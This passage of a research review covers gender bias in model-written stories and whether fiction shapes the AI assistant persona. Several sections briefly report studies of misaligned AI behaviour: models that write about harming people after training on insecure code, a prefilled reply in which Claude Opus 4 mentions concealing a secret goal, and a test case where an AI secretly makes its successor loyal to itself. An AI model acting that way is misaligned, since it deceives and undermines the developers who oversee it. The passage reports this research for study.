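It also isn't clear that neutral characters take the place of female ones. If the models had to choose a gender in every story and kept their present ratio of 95 males to 5 females, the share of female animals would rise from about 2% to 5%, but the share of males would rise from 41% to 95%. Neutral language would then hide a strong preference for males and reduce its effect. It would cause the shortage of females only if the models would otherwise have made many of the neutral animals female, which the experiment can't show.

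The differences between models don't suggest a simple trade-off between neutrality and female representation either. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but when it gave an animal a gender, the animal was female 22% of the time, close to the 25% for people. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the least neutral and made the animal female only about 3% of the time. Mistral Medium was very neutral, but the animals it gendered were almost all male.

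The role of post-training is also uncertain. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers had not added safeguards for them, but a general tendency to avoid pronouns could carry over from stories about people. Wan and colleagues found that refusals to answer questions about gender were closely associated with post-training, so post-training is a plausible source of the neutral stories. No one has given the animal prompt to a base model, although OLMo 3's base model is freely available.

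### Why workers and animals give opposite results

The same model can produce both results. GPT-4o wrote mostly women in the occupation study and almost no female animals. OLMo 3 also wrote many female workers and few female animals. The difference must come from what the researchers asked for or from how training affects each kind of story.

The requests differ in how easily a model can leave a character's gender unstated. Chen and colleagues required a full name, which nearly always reveals a gender, and Spillner asked for a whole day in a person's life, which is awkward to describe without "he" or "she". An animal in a three-sentence story needs neither a name nor a pronoun. This can explain why so many of the animals are gender-neutral, but not why 95% of the others are male.

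The male majority may remain because post-training has mostly dealt with human jobs. Researchers, journalists and developers have tested for years how models portray doctors and nurses. Raters would probably notice if every doctor were a man, and they might reward answers that include women. Fewer people would object to a male bear. The masculine default could then persist for animals, while training overcorrected it for well-known professions. This would also explain why Spillner's butchers stayed male.

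The explanation is plausible but untested, and the OLMo 3 base model doesn't fully fit it because it already wrote many women workers. Human stories may also differ in the same direction. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that female human characters became more common over time in twentieth-century children's books, but female animals did not. A model that learned this difference from fiction would write more women than female animals even before post-training, though probably fewer women than the chat models do.

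The occupation studies also lack a human baseline. They compare stories with labour statistics and stereotype ratings, neither of which shows how often a present-day writer would make a fictional lawyer a woman. Some of the surplus of women might disappear if the models' stories were compared with stories people wrote from the same prompts.

Researchers could test these explanations by changing one feature of the story at a time. They could ask for the full name of a bear who works as a doctor, or for three sentences about a doctor with no name. If the named bear were usually female, the cause would be the request for a name or the profession. If it were still usually male, the difference between people and animals would matter more. Researchers could also run the same prompts on base models to see which differences exist before post-training, and train matched models with and without fiction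 to see whether any of those differences come from stories.

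## How models portray the men and women they invent

In tests from 2021 to 2026, models tended to connect female characters with warmth and appearance, and male characters with power and assertiveness, as novelists often have. These differences remained even in newer models that write mostly about women, although some details changed.

### GPT-3 continues sentences from 402 novels

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) tested the original GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, with tools that Bamman and others had developed for studying novels.

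1. BookNLP found 2,154 main characters in 402 contemporary novels in English, which included bestsellers and Pulitzer Prize winners.
2. For each character, the researchers drew ten random sentences that contained the character's name but no "he" or "she".
3. GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, which produced more than 100,000 stories.
4. For comparison, the researchers took a passage of similar length from the original novel, beginning with the same sentence.
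5. They labelled the character as male or female in each story if at least 75% of the pronouns agreed. If there were no pronouns, they used titles such as "Mrs" or first names.

The opening sentences leave the character's gender open, so GPT-3 could make the same character a man in one story and a woman in another. One opening, from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, is about someone called Douloti. In one continuation, Douloti is a man who is content to know why his mother left, and in another, a woman who senses the sympathy of a Sister Nenn. Lucy and Bamman collected 7,334 such paired stories. Because both stories in a pair share the same opening, it can't explain differences between them.

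A topic model then sorted the vocabulary of the stories and novels into 50 topics. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the text each topic filled when the main character was a woman. A minus sign means the topic filled more of the text when the character was a man.

| Topic | Typical words | All GPT-3 stories | Paired stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | really, want, feel | 1.8 | 1.0 |
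| Family | baby, sister, mom | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Appearance | hair, face, eyes | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Politics | country, government | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Machines | ship, pilot, computer | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| War | soldier, enemy, battle | −0.8 | −0.6 |

These differences are larger than they look, because with 50 topics the average topic makes up only 2% of the text. The difference for family is half as large in the paired stories, so much of it probably came from the opening sentences, but the difference for appearance hardly changes.

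When an opening was about family, GPT-3 also stayed with the subject more if it made the character a woman, while it stayed with politics more if the character was a man.

To study the characters themselves, Lucy and Bamman collected the verbs and adjectives attached to each one. They used word embeddings to measure how close these words were to lists of words for appearance and intellect. Power needed an extra step, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" appear in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings. The researchers averaged 113 words for strength and 141 for weakness, and scored each word *x* by

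power(*x*) = cos(*x*, average of strong words − average of weak words)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A positive score therefore means a word is closer to strength than to weakness.

Female characters scored higher on appearance and male characters on power, in both the novels and GPT-3's stories. These differences remained in the paired stories. Female characters also scored higher on intellect, but that difference was no longer statistically significant in the paired stories.

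Lucy and Bamman also tested whether the opening could change these scores. Openings with verbs of thinking, such as "interpret" or "critique", led to more intellectual descriptions. Openings with powerful verbs had no comparable effect on power. Even after these openings, characters who weren't men had less power on average than male characters in general.

The pattern of topics in GPT-3's stories was close to that in the novels, with a correlation of 0.84. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model portrays men and women as novelists do. But the stories began with the same sentences as the novel passages, which would make them more alike, and the correlation covers all of GPT-3's stories, not just the pairs.

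We also can't tell from the pairs whether a character's gender shaped the plot or the reverse. If GPT-3 began to describe a battle before it used any pronoun, the battle may have made "he" more likely. Either way, the model had learned from pretraining alone to connect men with war.

### Stories about a stereotyped trait

Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, worked in the opposite direction, giving chat models a trait and measuring whether the story became more male or more female. Five models wrote 148,082 short stories in words a three-year-old would understand. Most prompts named one, two or six items from a list of 25 traits and three kinds of ending. The researchers drew on psychological research to class 12 of the items as masculine (such as "aggressive" and "leadership"), 12 as feminine (such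 as "caring" and "gossiping") and the rest as neither.

They counted the gendered words and names in each story and subtracted the female share from the male share. If 70% of these words are male and 30% are female, the gap is 0.4. The last column of the table shows how often a story's gap moved in the direction the psychological research predicts. Chance would give 50%.

| Model | Gap with no trait | Change with a feminine trait | Change with a masculine trait | Moved as predicted |
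|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-7B | −0.057 | +0.029 | +0.063 | 51.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 0.426 | −0.127 | +0.070 | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.386 | −0.225 | +0.144 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.468 | −0.129 | +0.055 | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.432 | −0.206 | +0.097 | 64.7% |

In every model except the smallest, feminine traits made the stories more female and masculine traits made them more male. Two traits of the same kind had a stronger effect than one, while a masculine and a feminine trait together roughly cancelled out. The exception was prompts with only positive traits, where even masculine ones such as leadership made the stories slightly more female on average. Masoudian and colleagues connect this with the "women-are-wonderful" effect, people's tendency to see women more positively than men.

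They also conclude that larger models follow human stereotypes more closely. The figures fit this, but the evidence is thin. There are only three DeepSeek models, and they differ in more than size, since DeepSeek built the largest on Meta's Llama and the other two on Alibaba's Qwen. The smallest model was also the worst at including the requested trait, according to both human and AI raters, so some of the apparent growth in stereotyping may come from larger models following the prompt better.

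They also conclude that naming any trait reduces the models' bias towards men, but there may be a simpler explanation. Only the prompts with traits asked for a story about humans. Without that instruction, a story for a three-year-old may well be about a bear or a rabbit, and Finkley and colleagues found that GPT-4o hardly ever makes animals female. The share of male words may therefore have fallen because people replaced animals in the stories.

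The sizes of the effects are also uncertain, because some of the article's figures are inconsistent. For R1-70B, the article reports an average gap of 0.150 for stories with one trait, but the changes in its table imply gaps of 0.161 for feminine traits and 0.530 for masculine ones. These could hardly average 0.150, whatever the values for the few neutral items.

The method also can't show which character has the trait. A story about aggression might have a male bully or a boy who stands up to a female one, and both versions could contain the same number of male words.

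### Bedtime stories for a daughter or a son

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) varied the gender of the listener. Its prompt asked for a bedtime story of 100 to 200 words with one main character and a moral. The prompt stated who was telling the story, which country the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. Sixteen models each wrote five stories for every combination of 12 narrators, 35 countries and the child's two possible genders. Removing refusals and failed attempts left 62,873 stories.

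They counted words from psychologists' dictionaries. "Agency" covers words about pursuing goals and acting independently, and "communion" covers words about warmth and connection with others. To compare sons with daughters, they calculated

*G* = log(rate for sons / rate for daughters)

while holding the model, narrator and country fixed. The percentage change is 100 × (e^*G* − 1), so the value of 0.082 for agency means that agency words were 8.5% more frequent in stories for sons.

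| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.1 | 34.9 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.3 | 46.0 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.5 | 19.6 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.1 | 23.8 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.8 | 32.3 | −14.4% |
| Morality | 30.7 | 31.2 | +1.7% |
| Family | 5.0 | 4.8 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.02 | 0.04 | +112% |

The career figure looks large but is based on only 320 words in the whole collection. The other differences are modest. In a 150-word story, a son would get about 5.2 agency words and a daughter about 4.8.

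The differences are consistent, though. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, and in each of the five repeats, the ratio of agency words to communion words was higher for sons than for daughters. The difference was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the ratio was about 49% higher, and smallest in Mistral 7B, where it could be due to chance. Averaged over the models, the ratio was also higher for sons for every narrator and every country.

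Parts of the pattern were less consistent. In GPT-4.1's stories, communion words were always more common for daughters, but agency words were slightly more common for sons in some repeats and for daughters in others. GPT-4.1's stories for sons differed mainly in having less warmth, whereas Gemma 3 12B's had more agency and about the same warmth. The narrator's gender made little difference to either, but the extra sociability in stories for daughters was greater when the narrator was a man.

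Three people then compared 50 pairs of stories without relying on individual words. They agreed well about which story had more agency, communion, ability or emphasis on family. But the word counts clearly matched their judgements only for communion, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero in such a small sample, so a story with more agency words does not reliably have a hero who takes more initiative. Muthukumarana and colleagues report how well the judges agreed, but not whether they found the stories for sons more assertive on average. All three judges were aged 18 to 25 and had backgrounds in engineering.

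The study doesn't separate the effect of the listener's gender from that of the hero's. A model may give a daughter a story about a girl and describe that girl as it usually describes girls, or it may choose a gentler story because the listener is a girl. Because the counts include every character, they would look the same in both cases.

The researchers could also read the child's gender from the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with more than 99% accuracy. But when they replaced some of the activity for a son with the activity for a daughter, or the reverse, the stories didn't change any more reliably than after a random replacement of the same size. They made the replacement at only one position in the prompt, so the information may affect the story in another way.

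### When most of the characters are women

GPT-3 wrote about more men than women, and many later chat models do the opposite when asked about people at work. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether the descriptions of men and women changed along with their numbers. Without mentioning gender, they asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. Most of the people the models invented were women.

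Mickel and colleagues then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender within the same occupation, so that "hospital" wouldn't count as feminine just because most of the nurses were women. They also asked the models explicitly for a woman or a man in each job. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the words that distinguished the women were closer to those for the requested women than to those for the requested men, and the equivalent was true of the men. The models therefore used some of the same stereotypes whether or not the prompt mentioned gender.

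Words about care, empathy, appearance, resilience, inspiration, academic excellence and advocacy were typical of women in more occupations than of men. The sports also differed, with yoga for women and basketball or golf for men. The main exception was family words, which were typical of men in more occupations. GPT-3's stories had linked family more with women. Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers may have intervened to counteract this stereotype, but the difference may also arise because professional biographies are a different kind of text from stories.

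On their measure, the descriptions became more stereotyped on average between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. But the measure uses only the words that already differ by gender and doesn't include how much of the text they make up, so it can't show whether a biography has one stereotyped sentence or ten.

Mickel and colleagues object to "resilience" because it suggests that women should overcome unfair conditions by individual effort, though some readers would take the word as praise. Chat models also use it widely for other characters. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 stories each about a woman, a man, a non-binary person and simply "a person", on topics such as buying a car or going to college. They counted "resilience" or "resilient" 27 times for women, 21 for non-binary people, 16 for men and 14 for the unspecified person. ChatGPT used the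 word most often for women, but it is also part of the model's general style.

The same stories suggest that more representation can bring its own stereotypes. The men's problems were mostly about work, and one story called its hero a provider, while the non-binary characters' problems were mostly about being non-binary, such as strangers using the wrong pronouns. One non-binary character saw a car as "a reflection of their fluid identity". A novelist would probably give non-binary characters ordinary motives at least some of the time, though with only 40 stories per group, these details may not be typical.

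Models may also rely on stock characters more than human writers do. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,400 model-written stories with 200 from Reddit and found that the models' protagonists were more often idealised or exaggerated types. This could strengthen gender stereotypes, but the study didn't compare male and female characters.

### Stereotypes from novels and from elsewhere

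Several of these portrayals closely resemble those in novels, which also link women with appearance and feeling. Stories for sons contain slightly more agency words than stories for daughters, which resembles men's slightly larger share of the actions that Stuhler counted.

Some of the women the models invent inspire others, advocate for diversity and excel academically. They sound more like the subjects of company profiles or university websites than characters in novels. The newer models also tend to use family words for men, which goes against the usual pattern in fiction. Either tendency could have come from post-training or from recent web text.

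Even a close match is weak evidence that fiction was the source. Masoudian and colleagues took their masculine and feminine traits from research on what people believe about men and women, and Muthukumarana and colleagues used dictionaries that psychologists made. A model that makes caring characters female matches those beliefs, which also appear in news, advice columns and social media. The people who rate a chat model's answers may share them. Lucy and Bamman's comparison is better because it uses novels, but they didn't compare GPT-3's stories with any other kind of text.

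Habits peculiar to fiction would be better evidence of its influence. Encyclopedias and news reports, for example, have little reason to mention who grins. If men grinned more than women in models' stories, as they did in mid-twentieth-century novels, fiction would be a likely source, but none of these studies measured this.

An author's gender may affect these portrayals less than the hypothesis about male-dominated fiction implies. Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein studied an online community of amateur fiction writers in *Shirtless and Dangerous*, the source of Lucy and Bamman's word lists for appearance and power. They found that dominant men and submissive women were common in nearly every genre, and that female authors were as likely as male ones to write such stereotypes. A model trained on stories like these could learn the same portrayals even if women had written all of them.

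## Whether the assistant persona is built from characters in the training text

A chat model can write about a warm heroine or a combative hero without resembling either when it answers a user. Fictional characters would affect the assistant persona only if the model built that persona partly from characters it learned in pretraining. There is fairly good evidence that models do this, but hardly any of it concerns gender.

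### One character out of many

According to the persona selection model, described by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many different characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AI systems. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues say that others had the idea before them.

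Some of the evidence comes from training that had much wider effects than intended. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also produced text about wanting to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave 38 as the number of US states, which was last correct in the 1880s. The training seems to have changed what kind of character the assistant was, since a person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and a person who uses old bird names is more likely to be from the nineteenth century.

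Assistants also sometimes describe themselves in ways that make sense only for a character. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. The tie suggests a man more than a woman, but this is only one anecdote. In another case, researchers wrote the start of a reply in which Claude Opus 4 mentioned concealing a secret goal. The model added that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training taught the model this answer.

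A strict version of the theory gives a prediction about gender. If post-training works like evidence about who is speaking, then

odds of a woman after training = odds before × (chance that a woman would reply this way / chance that a man would)

As an invented example, suppose that 30% of the helpful experts in the pretraining text are women, so the odds are 3 to 7, and that post-training rewards replies that these women are twice as likely to give as the men. The odds that a rewarded reply comes from a woman are then 6 to 7, or 46%. If men and women are equally likely to give the rewarded replies, the figure stays at 30%. A skew in pretraining would therefore carry over to the persona by default, but a fairly small difference in the style that developers reward could remove most of it. The relevant skew would also be among people who sound like the assistant, and it could be very different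 from the skew among all characters in novels.

Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The user was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle, which the assistant prefers, and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model assigned a probability of 88% to the result that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. In experiments of this kind, its base version usually gave each result about 50%. Text prediction alone gives no reason to expect coins to favour the assistant, so post-training must have done more than select which character speaks in the assistant's turn.

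They are also unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a model that has its own goals and only plays the character to a neutral simulator in which any goals belong to the character. Much heavier post-training could weaken the connection with pretraining, although they had seen no sign of this during 2025. They add that current methods may detect representations reused from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the theory seem better supported than it is.

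Danilov and colleagues found that nearly all the features behind the assistant's typical habits and identity, such as offering help and reassurance, were active in at most 2.2% of the stories, which complicates the comparison between an assistant and a fictional character. But they had already discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, and these may have included features that all characters share. Characters in stories also have little reason to ask whether a user needs more help.

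### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about one kind of character shapes the assistant. Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out documents about AI or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the text, and replaced them with other documents. For the third and fourth, they added about 1% of synthetic documents to the ordinary text. When the stakes are high, the AIs in these documents behave badly in the third model's text and well in the fourth's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

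The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intend. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the new AI loyal to the old one. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these situations, and the other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations not covered. All four models later went through identical post-training. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action when told they were an AI.

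| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, covered situations | Base model, other situations | After post-training, covered situations | After post-training, other situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Ordinary plus bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary plus good AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

In the covered situations, the documents about good AIs lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points in the base model and by 22 to 29 points after post-training, depending on the instructions that came with the question.

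The effect of the documents about bad AIs is harder to explain. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the final rate of misaligned choices was about 47%, higher than the ordinary model's. They trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours on high-end chips, so it isn't clear how much these results would vary by chance.

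The filtered model may be the best guide to what an existing skew in the training text can do, because filtering removes text that people wrote rather than adding documents made for the experiment. In the covered situations, filtering lowered the rate by 14 points in the base model and by 4 to 10 points after post-training. This effect was noticeable but much smaller than that of the documents about good AIs.

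Stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers added public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They think the stories may have been less effective because they are mostly about plot, scenery and other characters, while the targeted documents describe how an AI should act in situations like those in the test. A second set of stories featured a virtuous being with an artificial name. The model trained on these stories did better than the ordinary model when told to be that being, but its training text had also been filtered, which might explain some of the improvement.

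Even if stories about admirable AIs have a limited effect on the assistant, the men and women in ordinary novels could affect it more, because novels mark gender through pronouns far more often than their characters face serious moral choices. The stories about AIs could also have changed the assistant in ways that a test of moral choices would miss.

The results for personality give the fiction hypothesis less support. The base models hardly differed in five broad traits, including extraversion and agreeableness. They differed more in unpleasant traits such as narcissism, but post-training removed most of that difference. A masculine or feminine manner is probably more like a personality trait than like a decision about loyalty to one's developers, so post-training might also remove most of any effect fiction has on it.

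### Where the assistant sits among 275 roles

*Alignment Pretraining* measures behaviour, whereas *The Assistant Axis* compares a model's internal activity when it answers as the assistant with its activity when it plays other roles. The paper applies a five-step method to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they made a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost. They wrote five instructions for playing each role and 240 questions to ask in all of them.
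2. Each model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer was in character, and the researchers left out those that weren't.
3. They averaged the model's internal activity over all the words of the remaining answers. The result for each role is a vector, a long list of numbers.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as itself.
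5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for the assistant. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

If the assistant's vector were (4, 1) and the roles averaged (1, 1), the axis would be (3, 0), though real vectors have thousands of numbers. The researchers also looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, without using the assistant's answers, and found one fairly close to the axis. Resemblance to the assistant therefore seems to be a major way characters differ inside these models.

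The table lists the roles and traits whose vectors were most similar to the assistant's, and the roles that were least similar.

| Model | Most similar roles | Most similar traits | Least similar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch |
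| Llama | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

Adding the axis to the internal activity of two base models, which have had no post-training, changed how they finished sentences such as "My job is to". They wrote more often about supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and less often about religious callings. This supports the idea that post-training builds on characters the model already has.

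Few novels have a facilitator or a summarizer as the hero. People in these roles appear more often in reports, manuals, reviews and online discussions. The pirates, poets and fools of fiction are very unlike the assistant. If the assistant's manner comes from human characters, many of them probably come from nonfiction. The share of women among people who write advice or moderate forums could then matter more than their share among novelists.

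None of the roles in the table has a gender by definition, and the article's main analysis doesn't measure gender. The traits are only weak evidence, because many people would associate "patient" and "supportive" with women and perhaps "strategic" with men, and all three are close to Llama's assistant. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant and told it that it was a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a name that suits either gender.

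Of the four roles that Danilov and colleagues tested, the English teacher, Jane, was closest to the assistant in style. In the deeper layers they examined, the assistant and Jane shared about twice as many features of style and subject as chance would predict. This doesn't show that the assistant is feminine, because teachers explain things, as assistants do, and Poppy, the dog in the study, also has a woman's name but was among the roles least like the assistant. The features for the assistant's identity and helpful habits were strongest in the factory robot. A fairer test of gender would compare Jane with a male English teacher.

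### How to measure gender along the way

Researchers could adapt the method behind the Assistant Axis to pairs of roles that differ only in gender, such as a woman and a man who both work as interpreters. Call the average vector for the female roles *F*, for the male roles *M* and for the assistant *D*. The assistant's position between them is

position = 2 × (*D* − (*F* + *M*)/2) · (*F* − *M*) / |*F* − *M*|²

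The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding up the results, and |*F* − *M*|² is *F* − *M* multiplied by itself in this way. The position is 1 if the assistant matches the female roles, −1 if it matches the male roles and 0 if it is halfway between. If *F* is (3, 1), *M* is (1, 1) and *D* is (1.5, 4), the position is −0.5, halfway between the midpoint and the male roles. The second number in *D* doesn't affect the position, because *F* and *M* have the same second number.

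A position of zero could mean that the assistant has no gender or that it mixes masculine and feminine traits. Adding nonbinary and machine roles would help distinguish these. The model might also have its female interpreters talk about different things, such as children, in which case the measure would partly reflect the topic. To avoid this, researchers could run the same answers through the model and change only the gender in the instructions. Even a clear result would not explain where the assistant's gender comes from. Linking it to fiction would require the same measurement in models pretrained with and without novels.

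### The assistant in other languages

A measurement made in English might not apply to the same model in another language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two are identical.

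The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969. The cosine between the English axis and those of other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so random variation can't explain most of the difference between Swahili and English. Languages with more web pages in Common Crawl tended to have axes closer to the English one, with a correlation of 0.774. Chinese was an exception, with a large share of the pages but a cosine of only 0.621.

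Yoo and colleagues suggest that the characters and descriptions of AI in the training text differ between languages, or that some languages receive different post-training. They couldn't test either explanation because the training data isn't public. Weaker role-playing in some languages may also contribute. The model played its roles fully in 82% of answers in the languages with the most web text but only 38% in those with the least. The researchers left out the weaker answers when they computed the axis, and the pattern held when they included them. No human checked the machine translations of the prompts.

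The study compares languages, not genders, but it suggests that English-language fiction might affect a model's assistant persona more in English than in other languages. Grammar could add to the difference. In English, an assistant can say it is "delighted" to help without indicating a gender, whereas in Spanish it usually has to choose between "encantado" and "encantada". Swahili uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she".

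### Machines called "he" or "she"

The assistant persona may be based more on fictional machines than on fictional people. Marks and colleagues point out that one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the assistant is an AI, so it will draw on the AIs in its training text. They worry about villains such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, both of whom are male.

There is some sign of these characters inside a finished chat model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model four questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and looked for the most active features, excluding those also active when they asked about the weather.

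The 12 listed features include ones for robots and androids, ghosts and souls, being trapped, employees in service jobs, and an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. Another is active when a text refers to a robot, AI or other machine with gendered pronouns such as "she" or "his". The model therefore seems to associate questions about itself with gendered machines. Fiction is a more plausible source of this association than software manuals, although people also call real devices "she".

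The feature covers pronouns of both genders, so its activity doesn't show whether the assistant is more like the machines called "he" or those called "she". The activity may not mean that the assistant has a gender at all. Templeton and colleagues warn that a model might use a feature for emotions to explain that it has none, and it could similarly use the pronoun feature to explain that it has no gender.

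Changing a feature's strength shows more about what it does. When the researchers reversed a feature for assistants in dialogue, the model's output described it as a person. When they strengthened a feature for gender imbalance in professions, the model's answer for how a sentence about a nurse typically continues changed from both "she" and "he" to just "she". A natural next test would be to strengthen the machine-pronoun feature while asking the model about itself.

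It would also help to know how many fictional AIs are male, but BookNLP, the software behind the long-run counts of characters, would find little evidence of gender in a name like "HAL". *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) has related data on the language used for people in science fiction and in general fiction. When a passage used "person" or "people", the word shifted towards a masculine alternative in 11.4% of cases in science fiction and towards a feminine one in 5.1%. In general fiction, the figures were 14.9% and 7.5%. For humans, at least, the masculine default is therefore about as lopsided in science fiction as in general fiction.

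People also tend to think of real robots as male. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which only 1% of participants gave a female name to a robot that didn't look human. In another study, hospital staff called a robot "he" though nothing about it suggested a gender. Novelists may well share this habit, but neither study counted fictional machines. Fiction has well-known examples of both male and female machines, including the female-voiced Samantha in the film *Her*.

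A list of titles wouldn't settle the question, because famous stories carry extra weight in training, and much of the text about them is discussion rather than the stories themselves. Training text also includes a growing amount of writing about real AIs. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already seems to influence the characters of newer ones. If those chatbots usually described themselves as having no gender, recent web pages may lead models to treat an AI assistant as an "it", regardless of which pronouns novels use for robots.

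## Whether people and classifiers hear the assistant as male or female

A model's internal activity can't show how its replies sound to readers. In experiments, readers tend to hear chat models as slightly masculine, though the topic or task can change this. When a prompt leaves an invented expert's gender open, models more often make the expert a woman than a man. Either result is hard to connect to novels, because readers have their own assumptions about men, women and machines.

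### Chats with a model told how masculine to be

In October 2026, Fadaei and colleagues had 1,060 American adults chat with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Each participant had five three-minute conversations with the same model, which gave 5,264 usable conversations. Participants knew their partner was an AI and were not allowed to ask about its gender.

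For each conversation, hidden instructions gave the model a number from 0 (very masculine language) to 6 (very feminine language), but no examples. Afterwards, the participant rated the model on a matching scale and explained the rating.

| Instruction to the model | Number | Average rating | Distance from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 | −1.24 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 | −1.02 |
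| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 | −0.73 |
| Neither masculine nor feminine | 3 | 2.73 | −0.27 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 | +0.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 | +0.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 | +1.27 |

The instructions changed how the models sounded, but less than the labels suggest. Going from one end of the scale to the other moved the average rating by only 2.5 out of a possible 6 points. Participants may have heard mild differences, or they may have disagreed with each other, which also pulls an average towards the middle. Some said they didn't want to rely on stereotypes.

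Models told to be neither masculine nor feminine received an average rating of 2.73. This is a small masculine lean, but much larger than chance would explain. At least half of these ratings were still neutral or feminine. Judging by the averages on either side of neutral, a model would need an instruction about a third of the way from "neither" to "slightly feminine" to sound neutral.

The masculine lean almost disappears at the ends of the scale, where the "very masculine" and "very feminine" models were about equally far from the midpoint. It is clearest in the middle, where the models gave the fewest cues. This could be because readers default to masculine when they have little else to go on, or because the models' neutral language is slightly masculine.

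Fadaei and colleagues warn that the middle condition is not an unprompted baseline, because the models were explicitly told to sound like neither gender. They were also told to chat like a real person, avoid formal or structured replies, and keep every message under 200 characters, which is almost the opposite of how an ordinary chat assistant writes. The experiment therefore tested a role the models played, and the usual assistant persona might get a different rating.

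### Topics, models and raters

Each conversation was about sport, relationships, commuting or nothing in particular. Under masculine instructions, participants heard the models as most masculine in conversations about sport and least masculine in ones about relationships. The order of topics was the same for all three models, but the differences between topics mostly faded under feminine instructions. GPT-5.5 generally sounded the least masculine of the three under masculine instructions, and Mistral Medium 3.5 sounded the most feminine under feminine ones.

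Participants cited both style and content in their explanations. Models given feminine instructions wrote longer replies with words like "aww" and "sweetie", while those given masculine instructions were brief and direct. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, like "my husband or brother". Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she had watched a game the day before. Participants saw yoga as feminine and basketball as masculine, and chat models assign these sports the same way in the biographies they write.

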